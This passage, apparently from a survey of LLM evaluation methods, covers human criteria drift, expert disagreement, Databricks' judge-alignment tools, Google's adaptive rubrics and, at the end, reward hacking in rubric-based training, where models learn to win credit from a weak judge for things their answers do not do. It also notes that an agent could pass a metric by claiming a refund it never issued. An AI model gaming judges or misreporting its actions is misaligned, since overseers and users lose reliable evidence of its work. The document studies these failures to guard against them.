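Together, the policy and length checks catch three of the four bad replies (75%) and wrongly fail one of the six good ones (17%), so alignment is 0.79. Adding the apology check raises the catch rate to 100% but also raises the false failure rate to 50%, so alignment falls to 0.67. The apology check alone fails 33% of the good replies, so EvalGen would reject it under the 20% limit used in the study.

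A thumbs down in EvalGen doesn't indicate which criterion the output failed. If two of four bad replies are too long and the other two are bad for different reasons, an accurate length check will catch only half of the bad replies. Four people in the study wanted to grade each criterion separately.

### What nine practitioners did

Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products with language models and gave them up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The participants thought aloud as they worked.

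Eight of the nine participants liked the criteria GPT-4 suggested, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. Two participants graded outputs before choosing criteria, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing many outputs that mixed proper nouns with other words, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two had also marked some outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, which makes the grades look stable even though the grader has changed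 their mind.

The prompt also included an instruction not to extract hashtags. One participant took this to mean that "Nike" should not be extracted from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked only for the # character. Grading more outputs could not help the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of the criterion.

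At the end, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. The researchers attribute the low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

### The comparison with SPADE

An earlier tool, *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), derives criteria from the changes a developer makes to a prompt, so nobody has to choose them. Each new instruction usually reflects a fault that the developer noticed. If the developer adds "not exceeding 100 words", SPADE suggests a check for length. It then searches for the smallest set of checks that catches the bad outputs without failing too many good ones. On nine applications, this produced 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures than simpler selection methods.

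The EvalGen team compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks: extracting facts from 84 medical records without revealing personal details, and writing 100 product descriptions. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received 16 per task and criteria the researchers had chosen.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
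|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 36 of the 49 bad outputs and SPADE caught 24. SPADE's checks included a search for phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used a judge to look for negative comments. On medical records, each tool missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. Neither set of checks would be safe to use alone, since one of the common faults was revealing personal information.

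The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from human criteria, because the tools also select checks differently. The researchers had apparently graded all the outputs before they chose the criteria, so they already knew the common faults. A developer starting a new project wouldn't have this advantage.

The prompt for the product descriptions included an instruction not to mention a product's weaknesses, which is probably why AutoMetrics later produced an "Avoidance of Weaknesses" metric from the same data.

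### Why early grades are incomplete

Graders need some idea of what makes an output good before they can grade it, but as they read outputs, they notice faults they hadn't thought of and find that some of their requirements were too strict or too vague. Their first grades therefore rest on incomplete criteria, and a metric fitted to those grades will also be incomplete. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

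This can distort the results of a regression like the one in AutoMetrics. Suppose an airline supervisor rates 80 conversations, and in ten of them the agent needlessly transfers the customer to a human. She rates the first five of these good, then realises how common needless transfers are and rates the other five bad. If she also rates half of the remaining 70 conversations bad, a metric that detects needless transfers won't correlate with her ratings. The regression would probably drop it, even though she now cares about needless transfers.

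Early grades are incomplete, but later ones might be good enough. If the supervisor's criteria settled after 50 conversations, she could regrade those 50 and continue. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. They compare this with courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their study can't show whether criteria eventually settle, since its nine participants each had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

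### Learning, inconsistency or the order of outputs

A grader who changes a grade may have learned something, may be inconsistent, or may be reacting to the outputs that came first. Someone who has learned a better standard should apply it consistently when regrading old outputs. An inconsistent grader should change grades in both directions. If order matters, people who see the same outputs in different orders should end up with different criteria. The EvalGen study tested none of these predictions.

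In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested graders' consistency by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh, written by a person, was the same both times. The participants didn't know it would be repeated.

The two ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. A single person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on the 10-point scale before the researchers could confidently distinguish the change from noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't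 change significantly either.

Despite the paper's title, these results look more like inconsistency than drift. Neither an idea's position in the survey nor the quality of the ideas before it had a significant effect, though 63 participants may be too few to detect a small one. But participants scored every idea on the same eight qualities and could not add others, so the study provides little evidence about whether graders discover new criteria as they grade.

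Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second survey. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The researchers conclude that drift produced the apparent gain. But the correction relies on one noisy rating per person, so the interval is wide enough to include a real gain. It is safer to conclude that the study didn't establish an improvement.

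There is better evidence that graders can learn something from outputs. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes a rubric after comparing several attempts at a task. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both show the right totals, but only the formulas will update when the data changes. A person might not think to require totals that update until they saw the two attempts side by side.

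On a spreadsheet benchmark, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written only from the task and the original spreadsheet. RubricCraft had access to the correct solution and more detailed instructions as well as the attempts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the attempts alone.

Revising criteria after seeing outputs can also lower standards. When the researchers revised rubrics using attempts by three different models, AI reviewers judged 11 of 19 revisions to be improvements and 4 to be worse. Some of the worse revisions accepted a mistake that all three models had made. The two EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns may have lowered their standards in a similar way, or may have realised the rule was too strict.

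The order of grading can matter even if a person's standards never change. Shankar and colleagues repeatedly picked 16 outputs at random from a set with fixed grades and had EvalGen choose checks based on each sample. How well the chosen checks matched the grades varied widely. EvalGen therefore alternates between showing the grader likely bad and likely good outputs, based on the results of its checks, which gave more reliable results.

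### When experts disagree with one another

If several people share the grading, differences between them can look like drift. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used the same rubric of eight qualities and trained together for 90 minutes. Their agreement was still poor, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.09 and 0.30 depending on the quality. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning ADHD.

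Graders agreed least on whether a response was clear about the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, because almost none reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, and a judge trained on the midpoint would follow a standard that neither of them holds.

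Jafari and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't resolve such differences, because they reflect different views of good care. Splitting the criterion might still help, because the two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response contains a reminder and whether it recommends professional help. They would then only have to settle how much the reminder matters.

Other medical studies find more agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined physicians' marks on whether responses in HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations, met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the marks were positive, chance would produce disagreement on about 35%, so kappa is roughly 0.36. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time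 on one clinical task and 88% on another.

Some of the disagreement in *HealthBench* may be avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, and on 13% of cases without uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians grading inconsistently. That share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

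In law, agreement depends heavily on what graders are asked. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two graders, was 0.65 when legal experts assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act in *AIReg-Bench* (2025) and 0.62 for the three legally trained annotators in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026). It was 0.10 in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged whether a simplified sentence kept its legal meaning. Asking smaller questions can increase agreement. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement on correctness improved by 11% when reviewers assessed an answer point by point instead of giving it one overall score.

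### Regrading and revising criteria

A developer can check whether a grader has adopted a new standard or is just inconsistent by mixing some old outputs into each new batch, without telling the grader which they are. Zhang and colleagues recommend such repeats. Suppose an airline supervisor regrades 20 conversations and changes six grades. If she were just inconsistent, with each change equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Six changes in the same direction would therefore suggest a new standard, and she should regrade the older conversations before anyone fits a metric to them. If three grades went up and three went down, the criterion probably needs clearer wording.

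When several experts grade, Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring their agreement on each criterion before averaging scores. Where agreement is low, the developer can keep each expert's scores separate and record the reasoning behind them. The researchers also suggest sending the most disputed cases to a person. For example, if an airline's supervisors disagree about whether agents may bend a rule for a bereaved customer, whoever sets the policy should decide, because averaging the supervisors' grades would create a rule that nobody chose.

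Criteria can also be revised at regular intervals. AutoLibra adds metrics after each round of comments, and Databricks' MemAlign, which the next section describes, updates a judge from expert feedback. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a rubric to predict an expert's comments, compares the predictions with the actual comments, and revises the rubric where they differ. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for building scoring rules, argues that besides finding criteria, developers must compare outputs with different scores and combine the criteria into rules that cover every case.

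Each revision of the criteria makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A developer should therefore keep the criteria fixed while optimising an agent, and rescore both the old and new versions of the agent whenever the criteria change. Some criteria should not adapt to the outputs at all. For example, an airline's rule against promising forbidden refunds should stay fixed even if supervisors may get used to seeing the agent break it, because the airline still has to pay those refunds.

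## How Databricks builds judges and corrects them with expert feedback

Earlier sections describe systems that each automate one part of evaluation. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, combined the parts in Agent Bricks, a commercial product launched in June 2025. The customer describes a task, and the software writes tests and judges, tunes the agent to do well on them, and takes comments from the customer's experts. One Databricks method uses such comments to change the agent so it gives better answers, and another uses them to change the judge so it scores more accurately.

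### Agent Bricks at its launch

Meng, Uhlenhuth and colleagues write in *Introducing Agent Bricks* that many companies' projects had stalled because nobody could tell whether the agent was improving. InfoQ (2025) reported that the product addressed this with a four-step workflow. First, the customer described the task and connected the company's data. The software then generated test cases, some of them synthetic, and wrote judges for the task. Next, it tried ways to improve the agent, such as rewriting its prompt or fine-tuning the model. Finally, the customer chose between a version optimised for quality and a cheaper one.

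Databricks' *Use Agent Bricks* gives instructions for Custom LLM, an early tool for text tasks such as summarising customer calls. The customer supplied a description and some data, or at least three examples of inputs and outputs. The software suggested criteria, and the customer accepted or rejected each one and could add others. The customer could also mark sample outputs as good or bad, with optional comments.

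Meng and colleagues cite the company's own benchmarks and customer testimonials as evidence for the product. Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, credits Agent Bricks with doubling its medical accuracy compared with standard commercial models. The North Dakota University System credits it with saving 30 days of trial and error. Neither testimonial includes a test set or an error rate. Only Hawaiian Electric's testimonial mentions human evaluation as well as judges, and it gives no figures.

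### What the product does now

Databricks has since relaunched Agent Bricks as a platform for developers. In *Agent Bricks*, presented at the company's 2026 summit, Tang, Uhlenhuth and colleagues (2026) described the original product as an experiment. Databricks' current documentation lists services for hosting agents, running their code safely, storing their memories and recording their trajectories. Two of the earlier tools still run: Knowledge Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents, and Supervisor Agent, which coordinates several agents. However, Databricks' *Agentic features* advises against building new agents with them.

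Developers now choose most of the metrics themselves. According to Databricks' *Evaluate and improve*, they can select ready-made judges for qualities such as correctness and fluency, reuse judges they have saved, or create new ones. These judges all run in MLflow, an open-source program for testing and monitoring AI systems. Developers can also ask Genie Code, the company's AI agent for data work, to set up an evaluation "with the right scorers", as Databricks' *Genie Code for agent observability and evaluation* suggests.

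Databricks is also working on learning from agents already in use. Chen, Tang and Zaharia announced that it had bought Quotient AI, whose software looks for problems in trajectories and turns them into signals for improving the agent. A later section on the coding agent Cursor describes the risks of training on live user behaviour.

### Comments that change the agent

Databricks built a method called Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF) into Knowledge Assistant. The method has to work out which future questions an expert's comment applies to and which part of the agent should change. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* illustrates both problems with a chatbot for a database company. The chatbot recommends weekofyear(), a function that works in several versions of SQL but not in PostgreSQL, the version the company's users prefer. An expert comments that answers should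 be compatible with PostgreSQL.

ALHF stores the comment in a memory. Later, a user asks how to find the difference between two dates in SQL, without mentioning PostgreSQL. The agent finds the comment in its memory and passes it to the components that need it. The component that searches the documentation adds PostgreSQL to its query, and the component that writes the answer gives PostgreSQL code. If a user asks which charting library to use, the agent should ignore the comment. Other comments can restrict what the agent reads. Meng and colleagues give the example of an instruction to ignore all data from before May 1990, which could become a filter on the documents.

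The same search could fail for an airline. Suppose a supervisor comments that the agent must look up a customer's membership before discussing compensation. The comment should apply both when a customer asks for a certificate and when a customer only complains about a delay. If the search doesn't find the comment when a customer complains, the agent will repeat its mistake.

Databricks tested ALHF on questions about its own documentation. The researchers had a reference answer for each question and a set of expectations that experts might have. They used those expectations to write short comments on some of the agent's answers, then tested the agent on new questions. One judge scored how well each answer matched the reference (completeness), and another scored how well it met the expectations (adherence).

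With 32 comments, adherence rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and completeness rose by 12 percentage points. Databricks summarises this as more than quadrupling answer quality compared with systems that received no feedback, but that can only describe adherence. Completeness would have had to start below 4% to more than quadruple by rising 12 points, and the agent's completeness was already comparable with that of leading systems. Databricks also reports a drastic improvement with only 4 comments, but plots it on a chart without giving the number.

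Adherence predictably started low, since no agent could have known the expectations in advance. The results on new questions do show that the agent applied the comments beyond the answers they were about. But the researchers based the comments on the same expectations the judge used for scoring. Real experts may contradict each other or leave out something important, and the test included neither problem. The competing systems received no comments, so the test doesn't show whether a searchable memory works better than pasting all 32 comments into an ordinary prompt.

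Two other figures for Knowledge Assistant are harder to interpret because neither comes with an explanation of how it was measured. In a testimonial, the customer Analytics8 reports a 40% increase in answer accuracy. Gonzales, in *Agent Bricks Knowledge Assistant Is Now Generally Available*, gives the company's claim of up to 70% higher answer quality than simple document search.

Databricks later made the feedback process faster. In the beta version, which Databricks' *Use Agent Bricks* also covers, experts reviewed a set of questions in a labelling session, and the customer then merged their comments into the agent's data. Databricks recommended at least 20 questions. Databricks' *Use Knowledge Assistant to create a high-quality chatbot over your documents* describes the newer process, in which an expert attaches a written guideline to a question and it takes effect as soon as the expert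 saves it. A mistaken guideline also takes effect immediately, so if the chatbot is already answering customers, it would be safer to try each guideline on a copy first.

### Comments that change the judge

Judge alignment means adjusting a judge so that its scores match those of human experts. Databricks' *MemAlign* does this without changing the judge's weights. In one example, a customer complains about being charged twice for a subscription. The support agent explains why and promises that one charge will reverse within five to seven business days. The judge approves the answer because it gives a cause and a timeline. An expert finds the answer factually correct but too cold, and wants it to begin with reassurance.

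MemAlign stores what it learns from such a comment in two places. The first is a list of general rules, which Databricks calls semantic memory. A language model turns the expert's explanation into a rule, such as "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language." The second, called episodic memory, holds individual cases, mainly ones that the judge got wrong.

To score a new output, the judge reads its original instructions, all of the rules, and the most similar stored cases (five in Databricks' experiments). Suppose a customer complains about a delay, an airline's agent offers a certificate too early, and the judge approves the conversation. If a supervisor corrects the judge, MemAlign might add a rule that the agent must confirm a customer is entitled to compensation before offering it. It would also store the conversation with the supervisor's correction. When the judge scores another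 conversation about a delay, it would read the rule and probably the earlier conversation too.

The judge uses every rule in every judgment, so a rule that is too broad can affect cases the expert never considered. The stored cases can limit this by showing the judge what the expert meant. Experts whose standards have changed can delete or overwrite old records, and MemAlign then updates its memory.

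Databricks compared MemAlign with three programs that rewrite a judge's prompt automatically, including GEPA and MIPROv2, which AutoMetrics also uses. With up to 50 examples, aligning a judge with MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03. The other programs took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. A judge aligned with MemAlign takes up to a second longer to score each output because it searches its memory.

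MemAlign's improvement in accuracy is less clear than its improvement in speed. On examples that the judges had already seen, MemAlign often exceeded 90%, while the other programs often levelled off between 70% and 90%. But MemAlign stores examples with the experts' corrections, so the judge may just be repeating a stored answer. On new examples, MemAlign did better than the other programs at judging whether answers were correct and about the same on the other four types of task.

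Databricks argues that one comment can state a rule that would otherwise take dozens of labelled examples to teach. Its experiment on one criterion gives this claim limited support. Comments had a slight advantage over labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. An expert with time for only a few cases should therefore explain each decision, while labels alone may be enough for a larger set.

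MemAlign is now the default method for aligning judges in MLflow. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* requires at least 10 trajectories with human feedback and recommends 50 to 100, with at least 30% of them negative. MLflow can't yet align judges that score a whole multi-turn conversation. This is a serious limitation for an airline, since an agent may make a promise in one turn and look up the customer's membership in the next.

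Databricks' main claim for judge alignment is that it improves agreement with people by 30 to 50%. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* gives the same range for a different quantity, the reduction in false positives and false negatives. If a judge agrees with experts 80% of the time, removing 30 to 50% of its errors would raise agreement to 86–90%, whereas raising agreement itself by 30 to 50% would take it above 100%. Neither claim comes with data, so a developer has to measure the improvement directly.

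Both sets of documentation include a short program that compares the judge with human labels before and after alignment. The developer has to give it trajectories that MemAlign hasn't used. The program skips trajectories without a human label but mistakenly includes them in the total, so if only half have labels, a perfect judge scores 50%.

### Nine judges for Genie Code

The most detailed public test of MemAlign comes from Databricks' own use of it to evaluate Genie Code. Genie Code writes notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and explanations. If a user asks it to predict which flights will be delayed tomorrow, for example, it explores the data, trains a model and makes the predictions. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) describes how Databricks built nine judges to score these notebooks,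 one for each aspect of the work.

Each judge gives a score of 1 for fundamental problems, 2 for acceptable work with gaps, or 3 for good work. It can also mark its aspect as not applicable, for example when there are no missing values to fill in. Human experts graded 50 notebooks using the same rubrics and wrote a short reason for each score. The researchers then calculated the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's:

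MAE = Σ |judge's score − expert's score| / number of notebooks

If the expert scores four notebooks 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the judge gives all of them 3, the distances are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the error is their average, 0.75. Nosov and colleagues found that the Genie Code judges tended to be too lenient in this way and to miss subtle flaws, such as training code that ran but made no logical sense.

The table shows the judges' error on the four aspects where they did worst and on one where they were already accurate. "Data imputation" means filling in missing values, and "MLflow logging" means recording the experiment properly. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the judges received MemAlign's rules but none of its stored cases.

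| Aspect | Before alignment | Rules and cases | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| Data imputation | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455 |
| Data exploration | 0.407 | 0.537 | no figure given |
| MLflow logging | 0.062 | slightly higher | 0.396 |

The researchers used four-fold cross-validation so that every score in the test came from a judge that hadn't seen the expert's grade for that notebook. They divided the 50 notebooks into four groups of 12 or 13, aligned a judge on three of the groups, and had it score the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

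This separation works only if the groups are really different. If two notebooks that analyse the same dataset end up in different groups, the judge may retrieve an almost identical notebook along with its grade. A developer copying this method should keep closely related cases, such as several attempts at the same airline customer request, in the same group.

The researchers highlight that MemAlign reduced error by 74–89% on the three aspects where the judges had done worst. Those were sensible aspects to fix, but they also had the most room for improvement. Their average error fell from 0.572 to 0.119 (79%). The judge got worse on data exploration, which had the fourth-highest error. Across all four aspects, the average error fell by 58%. If the errors for the other five aspects had stayed the same, the average for all nine would have fallen by about 0.14 points, compared with 0.45 for the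 three highlighted aspects.

Picking the worst results can also exaggerate an improvement through regression to the mean. A judge's scores vary between runs, so aspects with unusually high errors in one run will tend to have lower errors in the next, even if nothing has changed. This probably explains only a small part of the improvement here, because the unaligned judge's error on data imputation was 0.474 in the main experiment and 0.455 in the rules-only one, a far smaller difference than the fall to 0.053.

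A bigger reason for caution is that the 89% reduction may come from as few as 19 notebooks. Scores are whole numbers, so errors of 0.474 and 0.053 correspond to 9 points and 1 point of total disagreement across 19 notebooks, or 18 points and 2 points across 38.

Nosov and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the result. They appear to have drawn 100 notebooks each time, although they had only 50, which would make the intervals about 30% too narrow. The three large improvements would probably still be statistically significant with correct intervals. The increase on data exploration wasn't significant even with the narrower interval, which ran from a decrease of 0.09 to an increase of 0.33.

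The human graders also disagreed most about data exploration, which the researchers suggest is why alignment failed. If one expert wants a chart of every variable and another thinks that is excessive, MemAlign will store contradictory cases, so the experts would have to agree on a standard first.

In the rules-only experiment, removing the stored cases eliminated the improvement on data imputation and made the judge for MLflow logging much less accurate than it had been without any alignment. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that 50 notebooks would be too few to provide useful comparisons, so the cases might confuse the judge. A developer who adds only experts' rules to a judge's prompt should therefore check that the judge hasn't become worse at things it used to do well.

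### Google's adaptive rubrics

Google's evaluation service automates the writing of criteria further than AdaRubric, which writes one rubric for each type of task. Google Cloud recommends "adaptive rubrics", in which a language model writes a new set of pass-or-fail tests for every prompt. In the company's example, the prompt asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy. The service tests whether the response summarises the article, has exactly four sentences and keeps an optimistic tone. A response that ends by mentioning problems with the electricity grid fails the tone test and scores 66.7%.

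All three tests count equally, so four cheerful sentences about a different article would also score 66.7%. The grid problems may have been an important part of the original article, and if so, the tone test penalises an accurate summary. Google Cloud lets customers review and change the tests, but few people would do that for thousands of prompts.

For agents, the service also uses the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* describes a metric for success over a whole conversation, in which criteria are generated from the user's inferred goal. The metric covers outcomes and confirmations in the agent's replies, not specific tool calls, so an agent could pass by telling a customer "your refund is on its way" without issuing the refund. An airline would also need Google's separate metrics for checking the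 agent's claims and tool calls.

### When the same system sets the test and reports the result

In the Custom LLM tool, Databricks' software suggested the criteria, tuned the agent, and then used its own judges to report how well the new version met them. Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its cloud, described a similar arrangement for Agent Bricks as a whole. The software kept trying other models in the background and notified the customer if one did better in Databricks' own evaluations. This is circular, because a mistake in the criteria or the judge affects both the tuning and the report. If no criterion covers forbidden promises, an agent that makes more of them can still score better.

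The reported improvement can be too high even if the criteria and the judge are perfect. Suppose the software tries 20 versions of a prompt, each of which really succeeds 70% of the time, and tests each one on 100 cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

If the scores are independent, the highest of 20 will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate on average. The winning version would appear to succeed 79% of the time, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same cases, and testing the winner on new cases removes it. The instructions for Custom LLM don't specify whether the final report used inputs that weren't used for tuning.

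The process is less circular because the customer could reject criteria, add their own and mark outputs as bad, and because MemAlign can correct a judge that experts disagree with. But the Genie Code experiment tested only the judges. Nosov and colleagues say the improved judges helped them find and fix gaps in Genie Code's guidance, but they don't report whether experts gave the notebooks higher grades afterwards.

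A held-out human check would answer that question. Before any tuning starts, the customer sets aside some inputs that neither the software nor its judges will use. After tuning, the old and new versions of the agent both respond to these inputs. Experts see each pair of responses in random order, without knowing which version produced which, and decide which is better. They should also write down anything wrong with either response, because a fault outside the criteria won't appear in the automatic report.

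About 100 pairs would be enough to detect a large improvement. If experts preferred the new version in 70 of them, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A 60–40 split would be borderline, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If the customer then uses the experts' comments to tune the agent again, the next check needs new inputs.

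A random sample is less useful for rare faults. If 5% of an airline's conversations contain a forbidden promise, a random sample of 100 will include only about five, which is too few to show whether a new version has reduced the rate to 2%. The airline should also hold out a set of difficult cases, such as regular members who claim to be Gold members and demand compensation, and have supervisors read every reply in that set.

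## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

The best-known measurements of reward hacking in language models predate rubrics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the optimiser picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and the improvement is gone at twice that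 distance. Reward models trained on more choices gave better results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data.

### Training on medical and science questions

A rubric seems harder to exploit than a reward model, because anyone can read what it rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this at Scale AI, a supplier of AI training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged 26 criteria.

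The models answered questions without calling tools or working through a task in several steps, so the results apply to agents by analogy. There were also no live users involved, unlike in the training of Cursor's coding agent, which the next section describes.

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. The reward was

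R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers desirable qualities, which have positive weights, and the second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights. "Makes a false claim" with a weight of −2 therefore has the same effect as "makes no false claim" with a weight of 2.

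Suppose a patient asks about a headache, and the rubric has four criteria. A short answer names the likely cause correctly and stops. A long answer covers everything but gets one fact wrong.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | met | met |
| Lists the warning signs | 3 | not met | met |
| Suggests a treatment | 2 | not met | met |
| Makes no false claim | 2 | met | not met |
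| **Reward** | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The long answer easily gets the higher reward, and nine more false claims wouldn't lower that reward any further. The short answer would get the higher reward only if the last criterion had a weight above 5.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained two models each in medicine and science, one with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers using the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

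The researchers also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal importance. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Because the strong judge scored about as high as the panel members, the panel isn't clearly right when the two disagree.

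### Credit for things the answer doesn't do

A rising reward can mean that the model is improving, that it is exploiting the judge's mistakes, or both. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues marked the model's answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which the judge had just started to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

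exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects those with weights of 3 and 2, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

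By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for things that no panel member could find in the answer. The rise was almost the same in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The level of the rate is harder to interpret than its rise. A judge whose verdicts sometimes change at random will keep giving new credit that the panel rejects, even if the model isn't exploiting anything. With the strong judge, the panel's mistakes may also account for part of the 15–21%. Even the rise could partly reflect slower real progress, because random errors would then make up a larger share of the new credit.

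Other measurements do show that training with the weak judge went wrong. The weak judge's reward kept climbing, but the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that this decline erased a quarter of the gain, but the loss is 19% by their figures. With the strong judge, the score was 0.316 at step 450. By both measures, the model trained with the weak judge still ended up better than the untrained one, though stopping halfway would have produced a better model.

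The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, the criterion asks for a drug's dose and how often to take it, and the answer gives only the dose.
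- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid. The criterion asks why a patient should stop taking a drug, and the answer only tells the patient to stop.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something similar or merely on the same topic, such as a general remark about side effects when the criterion names a particular one.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The judges in RuVerBench also tended to accept partial evidence. Splitting a criterion that contains an "and" into two criteria should prevent some of these errors. For an airline's agent, "checks the booking and explains the refund rule" would become two criteria.

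### Preferences hidden in the judge

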